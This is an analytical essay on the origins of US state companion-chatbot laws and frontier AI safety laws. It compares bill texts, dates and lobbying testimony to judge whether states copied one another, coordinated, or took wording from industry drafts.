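By September 2026 twelve states had laws on companion chatbots, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states that spring, 53 per cent of them from Democrats and 46 per cent from Republicans. Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) found that the laws that passed share one basic structure. A few duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, protect every user, and a second set protects minors.

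In March 2026, *Six states, one playbook*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that the close resemblance between bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska "suggests they were coordinated in some form". It also reported that Google had intervened on at least three of them. Several of the bills and much of the testimony are public, so anyone can check a good part of the claim clause by clause.

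### The dates

The dates below come mainly from the states' own records. The other sources are AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025) and LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) for California, FastDemocracy's *Relating to artificial intelligence companions* (2026) for Oregon, and Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) for New York, Idaho and Nebraska.

| State and bill | Introduced | Passed | Duties begin |
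|---|---|---|---|
| New York, S-3008C | 2025 | 2025, before California | 5 November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | 30 January 2025 | 11 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Washington, HB 2225 | January 2026 | March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Hawaii, SB 3001 | 23 January 2026 | By June 2026 | 14 July 2026, on signature |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | 2 February 2026 | 5 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Nebraska, LB 1185, then LB 525 | LB 1185 by 18 February 2026 | LB 525 by 14 April 2026 | 1 July 2027 |
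| Colorado, HB 1263 | 19 February 2026 | 12 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Georgia, SB 540 | By 6 March 2026 | By June 2026 | 2027 |
| Idaho, SB 1297 | By 18 March 2026 | Early April 2026 | 1 July 2027 |
| Connecticut, Iowa, Rhode Island | Early 2026 | By June 2026 | 2027 |

Nebraska enacted its chatbot rules in LB 525. An investigator could easily have missed this by following only LB 1185, which Transformer expected to die in committee, and would then have recorded a failure.

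The laws cluster in spring mostly because of when legislative sessions end. Oregon's final vote came three days before its session had to end, Colorado's came one day before adjournment, and Nebraska acted in the last month of its session. Session calendars don't explain the total as easily, because ten new laws in a year is about five times the usual pace for a state policy.

The Idaho and Nebraska laws both start on 1 July 2027, a less common date. Idaho's laws normally start on 1 July, but both states waited until 2027, which is slight evidence of a link between the two texts.

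### The deaths and the lawsuits

A Florida mother sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose app lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A judge let the case proceed in May 2025, and the companies settled it in January 2026. Legislators heard about the case. The Imua Alliance, a group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, described both the death and the settlement in a file of testimony that opens with the Hawaii State Department of Education (2026). In January 2026, Kentucky also became the first state to sue Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*.

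The Future of Privacy Forum counted 13 such lawsuits and noted that many bills target what the plaintiffs complain about, such as designs that make users emotionally dependent. Two legislatures could therefore write the same prohibition because they read the same court filings.

Some of these events came too late to have started the bills. California's sponsors introduced SB 243 in January 2025, about ten weeks before the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose parents allege that ChatGPT told him to end his life. At most, his death helped the bill along. Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* reports that it especially affected the bill's sponsor, Steve Padilla. Axios' *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations* (2026) described Washington's proposal on 9 January and mentioned settlements from the same month, so the drafters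 had probably finished most of their work before the companies settled.

Legislators' stated reasons can mislead too. Hawaii's act opens with findings that cite a New Mexico jury's $375 million verdict against Meta. But the jury reached that verdict in March 2026, two months after the bill was introduced, and a committee of both chambers added the findings at the end of April.

Colorado's sponsor, Representative Sean Camacho, gave a more local reason. He told The Colorado Sun (2026) that constituents had reported chatbots "sexually grooming" their children, and that only the state's tax-limitation law had come up more often between legislative sessions. His account is consistent with an independent response, although national news may also have influenced constituents' concerns.

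### Three provisions compared

| Text | What counts as a chatbot | A bot inside another service | When duties to minors apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, enacted | Can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Exempt in a video game if it sticks to the game | Operator "knows" the user is a minor |
| Oregon, enacted | Simulates a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue | Exempt in a video game if it sticks to the game | "knows or has reason to believe" |
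| Hawaii, introduced | Primarily simulates human conversation | Exempt | "knows or has reasonable certainty" |
| Colorado, introduced | Primarily simulates human conversation | Exempt | "knows or has reasonable certainty" |
| Hawaii, enacted | Almost the same as Oregon | Not exempt | "knows or has reasonable certainty" |
| Idaho and Nebraska | Primarily simulates human conversation | Exempt in the March bills | Restricted in the March bills, according to Transformer |
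| Georgia | Human-like and sustains a relationship | Not exempt in the March bill | Operator must also estimate age in some cases |

Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) seems to combine the 2025 laws of New York and California. Its definition, based on a chatbot's behaviour, follows New York's. Its exemptions cover the same three groups as California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025): business tools, bots confined to a video game and voice-controlled speakers.

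The Hawaii and Colorado bills are much closer to each other than to either of those laws. Hawaii State Legislature's *S.B. No. 3001* (2026), in the version of 23 January, and Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), introduced four weeks later, both exempt six kinds of product:

1. products for developers or researchers
2. features within other software
3. tools limited to a narrow topic
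4. products marketed to businesses
5. voice assistants
6. tools that a business uses internally

The two lists have almost the same words and the same order, which is neither alphabetical nor an obvious ranking. Both bills also apply their duties to minors when an operator has "reasonable certainty" about a user's age. That wording is odd, because "actual knowledge" is a stock phrase in American privacy law. Two drafters are very unlikely to have written these clauses independently.

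Both bills also took text from California. Hawaii's bill copied California's definition of artificial intelligence word for word. It called the product a "conversational artificial intelligence service" except in the reporting clause, which referred to "a chatbot response". California's law has "a companion chatbot response" at the same point, so somebody evidently changed the terms and missed one. Colorado's bill started annual reports on 1 July 2027, the same date as California's, although its other duties began six months earlier.

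The definition in Hawaii's bill covered any system "integrated into" another application but exempted features "within another software application". A single drafter would be unlikely to write both, so the definition seems to have had two authors. Perhaps a legislator's staff widened a borrowed definition and left its exemptions unchanged.

Colorado's bill is probably not a direct copy of Hawaii's. It lacks the wording about integrated systems, and it requires parental controls for users under 13, where Hawaii's bill had 16. It also bans romantic role-play between adults and minors, which Oregon's law bans but Hawaii's bill didn't mention. The simplest explanation is that the Colorado and Hawaii bills both drew on a third text, though a drafter who had the Hawaii and Oregon bills could have produced the same mixture.

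A shared three-hour reminder is no longer much of a clue to a bill's origin. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists ten pending bills that had passed at least one chamber by 18 March, and nine of them used that interval. New York had adopted it before California passed its law, so even California may have borrowed it.

### Which text was the template

Published accounts differ on which earlier laws the bills drew on. LexBlog reported that Oregon's bill was modelled on California's law. Transformer compared six other bills with Oregon's law, which it described as recently passed, and treated their exemptions as new. Orrick wrote that Idaho's act closely follows Nebraska's. Camacho said that Colorado's bill incorporated parts of other states' measures, and The Colorado Sun named California, Maine and New York as states that already had chatbot laws.

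Hawaii's sponsors introduced their bill ten days before Oregon's, and Colorado's appeared on 19 February, the day Oregon's Senate first passed SB 1546. Neither bill can have come from the final text that Oregon's legislature passed in March. Their drafters might have seen an earlier version, because Oregon legislators filed the bill before the session opened. But Oregon's law lacks the exemption for features within other software, the clause that worried Transformer most, so it is probably not the source of that clause.

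Idaho's legislature passed its bill in early April, before Nebraska's became law on 14 April, so if Idaho followed Nebraska, it followed a bill that was not yet law. The date of each bill's first public version would show whether that was possible. For Nebraska, the investigator would also need the date when legislators added the chatbot text to LB 525.

Camacho's account fits the reporting clause but doesn't explain the six exemptions. California's law doesn't have them, and the tracker lists only a disclosure duty for Maine. New York's law is an unlikely source because it was the model for a quite different definition.

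These accounts conflict less if each describes a different part of the laws. California and New York supplied much of the structure, and the list of exemptions came from somewhere else. California's legislature amended SB 243 before passing it, so a clause missing from the final law could still have come from an earlier draft.

The list of exempt software in Oregon's law includes "education" twice in the same phrase. If a 2027 bill repeats this slip, its drafter almost certainly had Oregon's text.

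### Google's part

Transformer based its inference on three features that the bills shared and Oregon's law lacked: the exemption for bots inside other services (except in Georgia), limits on lawsuits, and narrow wording about users' ages. The limits on lawsuits are weak evidence. In Gluck and Fryc's tracker, seven of the ten pending bills left enforcement to the attorney general alone, including bills in California, Iowa and Pennsylvania that Transformer did not list. The other two features are better evidence, and the Hawaii and Colorado texts confirm Transformer's account of both.

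Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the exemptions or Google's role in the drafting. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had not seen a model bill, but he said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with lawmakers on individual provisions. If that is accurate, similar clauses could have reached several states without a complete draft, and those clauses would still be a case of coordination by an outside drafter.

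Marjorie Connolly of The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, told Transformer that lobbyists routinely supply full bills and use other groups to simulate local support. She was describing a general practice, as in the Workday case, so her remark adds little evidence about these six bills.

Google's testimony of 10 February is more informative. It is in a committee file that opens with the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026). Google called the bill "thoughtful and effective" and requested eight changes. The table compares seven of them with the version that became law, the Hawaii State Legislature's *S.B. No. 3001* (2026).

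| Google's request | Hawaii's act |
|---|---|
| Remind minors every three hours, not every hour | Every hour |
| Drop the required protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content | Dropped |
| Drop a warning that the service may not suit minors and a notice of the operator's liability | Dropped |
| Cover only people with accounts, not guests | Adopted |
| Remove the wording on systems built into other services | Removed, along with all six exemptions |
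| Delete the clause that makes violations an unfair or deceptive practice | Kept, but private lawsuits remain barred |
| Allow companies a year to prepare | Refused |

Google said the three-hour interval would match California and New York and avoid an "unworkable patchwork" of state laws. The interval was in the bill by 18 March, but the Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 95-26* (2026) records that negotiators from the two chambers changed it back. Some of Google's other requests stayed in the bill, but they may have had other supporters, so this doesn't prove that Google caused each change.

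The testimony also shows why Google cared about bots inside other services. It gave Google Maps and the Gemini chatbot in Google Docs as examples of products the bill shouldn't cover. The bill already exempted such features, so this public request can't be the source of the exemption. Any earlier contribution by Google would have to be in private correspondence.

A company that had written the Hawaii bill would have had little reason to request eight changes to it. But the sponsors could have started from a company's draft and made it stricter, which would also explain the contradictory definition.

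In its testimony, Google praised Hawaii's bill for guaranteeing tools to parents of children under 13, but the bill set the age at 16. Colorado's bill, which appeared nine days later, set it at 13. Google's witness may have been describing a template or another state's draft. However, federal children's privacy law also uses 13, so anyone who works in the field could have made the mistake, and on its own it is weak evidence of a shared draft.

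In February, the Hawaii attorney general's office suggested a definition of "crisis intervention" that appears word for word in the state's act. This is the best-documented outside contribution to the act.

The technology industry was divided over the bill. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Hawaii SB 3001* (2026) objected to its privacy rules and penalties. Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1829-26* (2026) lists two more industry groups as opponents, and Google and the Transparency Coalition as supporters. Jai Jaisimha, a co-founder of the coalition, still called the bills' wording on minors a "technical loophole". These positions are evidence against an industry-wide plan, but they don't rule out a campaign by Google alone.

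Advocacy groups were also possible drafters. Suicide prevention and mental health advocates promoted Oregon's bill, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*. Three consumer and children's groups wrote and published a stricter model bill, described in EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*.

Five of the six states on Transformer's list passed a chatbot law in 2026, compared with five of the other 28 states where the Future of Privacy Forum had found bills. Most of the bills Transformer chose were already advancing, and bills that a large company supports tend to meet less resistance whoever wrote them, so the difference may not be the result of an effective campaign.

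### A verdict for each layer

**States mostly chose this topic independently, in response to a common shock, with some diffusion.** Members of both parties introduced bills, and the Future of Privacy Forum found eleven ways of defining a chatbot among them. One organiser would probably have produced less variety. California's example must have helped, as Padilla hoped when he spoke of setting standards for the rest of the country. Finding messages in which one organisation recruited sponsors in several states during 2025 would weaken this conclusion.

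The structure was copied, at least in part. The stray "chatbot" in Hawaii's bill and the reporting date in Colorado's both point to California's text, and Camacho acknowledged borrowing from other states. Oregon's definition probably came from New York. None of this required an agreement between legislatures. The Idaho and Nebraska bills should be classed only as "related" until someone compares their first versions with the others.

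The exemptions in the Hawaii and Colorado bills, as introduced, are related and probably came from the same source. That source was most likely an industry draft, because industry benefits from the exemptions and Camacho said the sponsors worked with technology companies to make the bill workable. Google is the most plausible author because it has supported similar bills elsewhere. But "placed" requires a record that somebody supplied the text, and the public evidence doesn't include one. In the Workday case, the record was a leaked draft and a sponsor's confirmation of receiving it.

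The verdict on exemptions also doesn't apply to all the later laws. Hawaii's act has no exemption list. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) keeps some exemptions but adds a duty to estimate users' ages, which makes it stricter than the wording Transformer had criticised.

The most useful records would be the two drafting files, whose internal numbers appear on the printed bills (2026-0290 in Hawaii and LLS 26-0420 in Colorado). If either file contains a company's attachment with the six exemptions, dated before the bill, the verdict for that state becomes "placed". If the same company supplied both states, the verdict becomes "placed" for both. If Colorado's file contains a staff memo comparing other states' bills, copying becomes the better explanation. The first versions of the Arizona, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska bills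 would also help. If one of them dates from before 23 January and has the same six exemptions, the search for the source would move to that state.

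## Worked case: rules for the most capable AI models since 2023

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Governments began writing rules specifically for them in late 2023. These rules show examples of open coordination, copying and separate design, and more of the borrowing is documented than in the chatbot laws.

### Three documents in three days

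On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. The same day the G7, a group of seven large democracies, published a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. On 1 November, 28 countries and the EU issued the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety.

Governments negotiated two of these texts together. The G7 had been working towards its code since a summit in Hiroshima in May, and the countries that joined the declaration, including China and every G7 member, approved its wording. The order was an American decision. It was the only one of the three that bound companies, requiring them to report to the federal government on their largest models.

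The dates were connected even though the order was drafted separately. In August, Britain had announced when its summit would take place, which gave other governments a reason to have something ready in time for it. The White House presented the order as support for both the G7 process and the British summit.

The order and the G7 code also both cover testing for dangerous capabilities and marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks. Leading AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to do both, and the White House said it had consulted 20 governments about those promises, including that of Japan, which chaired the G7 that year. The promises are therefore a plausible common source. However, only the order contained a numerical threshold, which is much easier to trace than a general promise to test.

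### One number and its descendants

The threshold applies to training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. A common estimate for a language model is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of word fragments in its training data. A model with 500 billion adjustable values, trained on 10 trillion word fragments, needs about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations.

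Biden's order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Less than six weeks later, EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ for the strictest duties in the AI Act. A model between the two thresholds would fall under the European rule but not the American one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier rules by the think tank CSIS, reports that in May 2026 one database listed three models above 10²⁶ and about fifteen between the two thresholds.

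Little is documented about why either government chose its number. The order gave no reason and treated 10²⁶ as a placeholder until the Commerce Department defined something better, which it never did. An article in Lawfare noted that the order covered models trained with more computing power "than any to date". Soon after the EU deal, the European Commission said its threshold would capture the most advanced models of the time, naming GPT-4 and probably Gemini. The American government was therefore aiming just above the existing models and the EU just below the best of them, which is enough to explain the factor of ten.

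The idea of a compute threshold may have had a shared source. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) gave 10²⁶ operations as an example. The order's drafters could have taken the figure from that paper, but no public record shows that they did.

CSIS says the order's figure became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. Laura Caroli, who co-wrote the piece, worked on the AI Act in the European Parliament, so this is close to a participant's account. It supports the view that the Europeans knew the American figure and chose a different one.

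The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois reuse the order's threshold and its wording, "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations". McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* also traces the Illinois threshold to the order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold, which was a placeholder in the order, still determines which models the three state laws cover.

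The shared threshold is poor evidence that any of these states copied another state, because each could have taken it from the order. Other details are more useful for judging whether one state copied another.

### California and New York

California's legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would have put duties on the operators of large computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and convened a group of experts. According to a California State Assembly analysis, Wiener's much narrower SB 53 "seeks to implement" the recommendations the group published in June 2025.

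New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in the same month. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature rewrite it, and she signed the rewritten version in March 2026.

The comparison below relies on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It also uses Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) for the first version of the RAISE Act.

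| Text | Models or developers covered | Catastrophic harm | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Over 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100m | Mass casualties or $500m in damage | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% |
| RAISE, passed June 2025 | Over 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100m, plus some cheaper models trained on a larger model's outputs | 100 people or $1bn | 72 hours | $10m, then $30m |
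| SB 53, signed September 2025 | Over 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties only for companies with over $500m in revenue | More than 50 people or $1bn | 15 days | $1m |
| RAISE, amended March 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours | $1m, then $3m |
| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours | $1m, then $3m |

The order of passage is misleading here because the New York law that takes effect in January 2027 is mostly California's text. New York passed its original bill three months before California passed SB 53, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (October 2025) said that SB 53 "mirrors" the New York bill.

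New York's first version probably also drew on California's SB 1047, which had the same 10²⁶ threshold, $100 million cost test and 72-hour deadline a year earlier. The deadline is the weakest evidence of this, because 72 hours is also a common limit for reporting data breaches. It is harder to say whether the New York bill then influenced SB 53. In July 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) still found a basic difference between them, since New York's bill would have barred the release of some dangerous models and Wiener's proposals concentrated on transparency and whistleblower protection. Both bills had a common source in SB 1047, which could account for much of what they shared.

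The later borrowing clearly ran from California to New York. Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal that copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). In the announcement quoted by Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), she said the law "builds on California's recently adopted framework" and creates a "unified benchmark" for leading technology states.

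An investigator could have reached the same conclusion from the laws' text alone. New York lowered its casualty threshold from 100 people to 50 and replaced its cost test with California's $500 million revenue test. The New York State Senate text lists the same ten topics for a company's safety framework as California's, in the same order. The legislatures' stated reasons also match, and both acts contain a finding that begins "While the major artificial intelligence developers have already voluntarily established". New York's definition of catastrophic risk includes California's phrase "theft by false pretense", although New York's penal code calls ordinary stealing larceny.

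New York's law differs from California's where its legislators won back provisions. City & State reported that they restored the 72-hour deadline and made it start when a company reasonably believes an incident has happened. They also required companies to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each of the ten topics, while California requires companies to describe how they "approach" them. The sponsors lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and the test based on computing costs, which would have covered developers with large investments but little revenue.

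On the public evidence, New York's rewrite is diffusion, however deliberate, because nothing shows that California took part. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, used the word "coordination" when it welcomed the alignment with California's law. Newsom had invited other states to follow California by describing SB 53 as a blueprint for them in his signing statement, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

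Hochul's reasons for borrowing from SB 53 are less certain than the borrowing itself. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Both explanations could be true, and companies that already had to comply with SB 53 had an obvious interest in New York copying it.

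### Illinois

Comparing introduction dates would wrongly suggest that Illinois and California acted at the same time. California's SB 53 dates from 7 January 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026) dates Illinois's SB 315 from 24 January. But SB 315 was then a bill on another subject. Legislators later used the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* to replace everything after the enacting clause, and the two chambers passed the result in May 2026.

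A better starting point is the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which SB 315's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, introduced in the Illinois General Assembly on 3 February 2026. It proposed a public computing cluster called ILCompute, and SB 53 had earlier proposed one called CalCompute.

The enacted law combines California's text with New York's:

| Feature of the Illinois act | In California's SB 53? | In New York's amended act? |
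|---|---|---|
| Framework describes how the company "approaches" ten topics | Yes | No, "in detail" how it "handles" them |
| Encourages reports about models below the threshold | Yes | No |
| 72 hours to report, starting from a reasonable belief | No | Yes |
| Company must file a statement of who owns it | No | Yes |
| Penalties of $1m, then $3m | No | Yes |
| Outside audit every year | No | No |

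A drafter would have needed both laws to produce this mixture. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) also describes the act as "modeled after similar laws in California and New York". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the core duties of the three laws "appear to be intentionally harmonized".

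The audit requirement has several possible sources. CSIS reports that an early version of the RAISE Act contained one, and that California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor of SB 315, had also included audits in his own Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. Comparing the Illinois audit requirement with the deleted passages would show whether someone revived old text or wrote new text.

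Drafters do reuse discarded text. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly opens with a sentence praising AI's benefits for "Illinoisans and the Illinois economy". It follows a sentence in California's SB 1047 and SB 53, except that the Illinois drafter dropped wildfire forecasting and added education. The next finding, which begins "If not properly subject to human controls", was in SB 1047 but not SB 53, so the drafter was probably working from SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed.

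Published summaries are too unreliable for comparisons this detailed. CSIS lists Illinois's reporting deadline as 15 days, but the act sets it at 72 hours. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that New York requires one independent audit, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine finds that only Illinois requires any. Either mistake would change which state Illinois appears to have followed.

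### What companies and advocates wanted

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. In April 2026 OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told an Illinois Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could lead by "advancing aligned frameworks", which would create a de facto national direction. Two months later OpenAI asked Congress to write recent state laws into federal law. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports this approach under the name "reverse federalism". But TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that Illinois was requiring auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

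This is good evidence that OpenAI wanted the laws to match, but much weaker evidence that it arranged the match, because Hochul had already chosen California's text and Edly-Allen had already introduced a bill based on that text.

A different Illinois bill has a more distinctive link to OpenAI. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced on 4 February, would have protected developers from liability for some catastrophic harms. It treated developers as compliant if they either accepted the EU's safety requirements or signed an agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had asked Newsom to accept the same two alternatives in August 2025. Few drafters would come up with that pair independently, but OpenAI's request was public, so the bill's drafter could have used it without contacting the company. Illinois enacted SB 315 instead.

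The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, worked on both the first and the last of the three laws. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an official analysis of SB 53, lists the group, along with Economic Security California Action and Encode, as the bill's "source", the term used in Sacramento for the organisations sponsoring a bill. WTTW News describes the group's policy director, Scott Wisor, as one of the advocates who helped shape the Illinois bill. Neither account specifies what text the group supplied in either state, and the Illinois drafters could have downloaded the California law themselves.

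### The European code of practice

The AI Act's duties for the largest models are broad, so the EU had experts and companies work out the details in a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security resembles the state laws in outline. Developers write a safety framework, assess and reduce severe risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents.

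The code's details are quite different from those of the state laws. It applies from 10²⁵ training operations and covers risks that the state laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation. Its reporting deadlines are 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. California's 15-day limit matches the last of these, but the EU has used steps of 2, 10 and 15 days in its medical device rules since 2017, so the match is only slight evidence of borrowing.

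CSIS argues that the rules evolved together because the same people worked on them, and rejects the idea that the EU exported its model. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired one of the code's working groups. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of another and co-wrote the California experts' report. Many of the same companies and advocacy groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic.

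The overlap made it easy for ideas to pass between Brussels and Sacramento but, like membership of the multistate group, it can't show that anyone changed a text because of it.

Company practice is a better-documented common source. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature says that major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice" and that the law's purpose is to make disclosure consistent. In mid-2025 Anthropic also published its own proposed transparency law for legislators to use. Comparing that proposal with successive versions of SB 53 would show whether California took wording from it as well as the general approach.

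AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank report on the three state laws, argues that required transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. If so, several legislatures could have decided to require published safety frameworks without influencing one another. That would explain why the states chose the same type of rule, but it can't explain why all three chose the same $500 million revenue figure or listed ten topics in the same order.

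### Verdicts for each link

| Link | Verdict | Where the evidence runs out |
|---|---|---|
| G7 code and Bletchley Declaration, each among its own members | Agreed, openly | Which government proposed which phrase |
| US order and those two texts | Similar, with connected dates | Whether allies commented on drafts of the order |
| The order's 10²⁶ and the state laws | Copied | Why the order used that number |
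| The order's 10²⁶ and the EU's 10²⁵ | Similar measure, separately chosen number | EU negotiating papers from late 2023 |
| SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act | Probably copied in part | A full comparison of the two texts |
| The first RAISE Act and SB 53 | Similar | Wiener's drafts from mid-2025 |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Copied, on purpose | Whether the two governors' staff spoke first |
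| Both laws and the Illinois act | Copied from both | Who combined them, and where the audits came from |
| Secure AI Project in California and Illinois | Involved in both; "placed" not established | What text it gave to whom |
| EU code and the state laws | Similar, probably with a shared source in company practice | Advisers' drafts and messages |

CSIS also says that key state lawmakers "coordinated legislative efforts", but gives no names, dates or documents. Evidence that sponsors made a commitment to each other before the votes would raise some of these verdicts from "copied" to "agreed".

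New York's records are the most promising place to look for evidence of coordination. The state keeps a public file, called a bill jacket, for each bill that reaches the governor, with letters and memoranda from agencies, companies and advocacy groups. The jacket for the RAISE Act could show who asked Hochul for California's wording, and whether any of them were in California.
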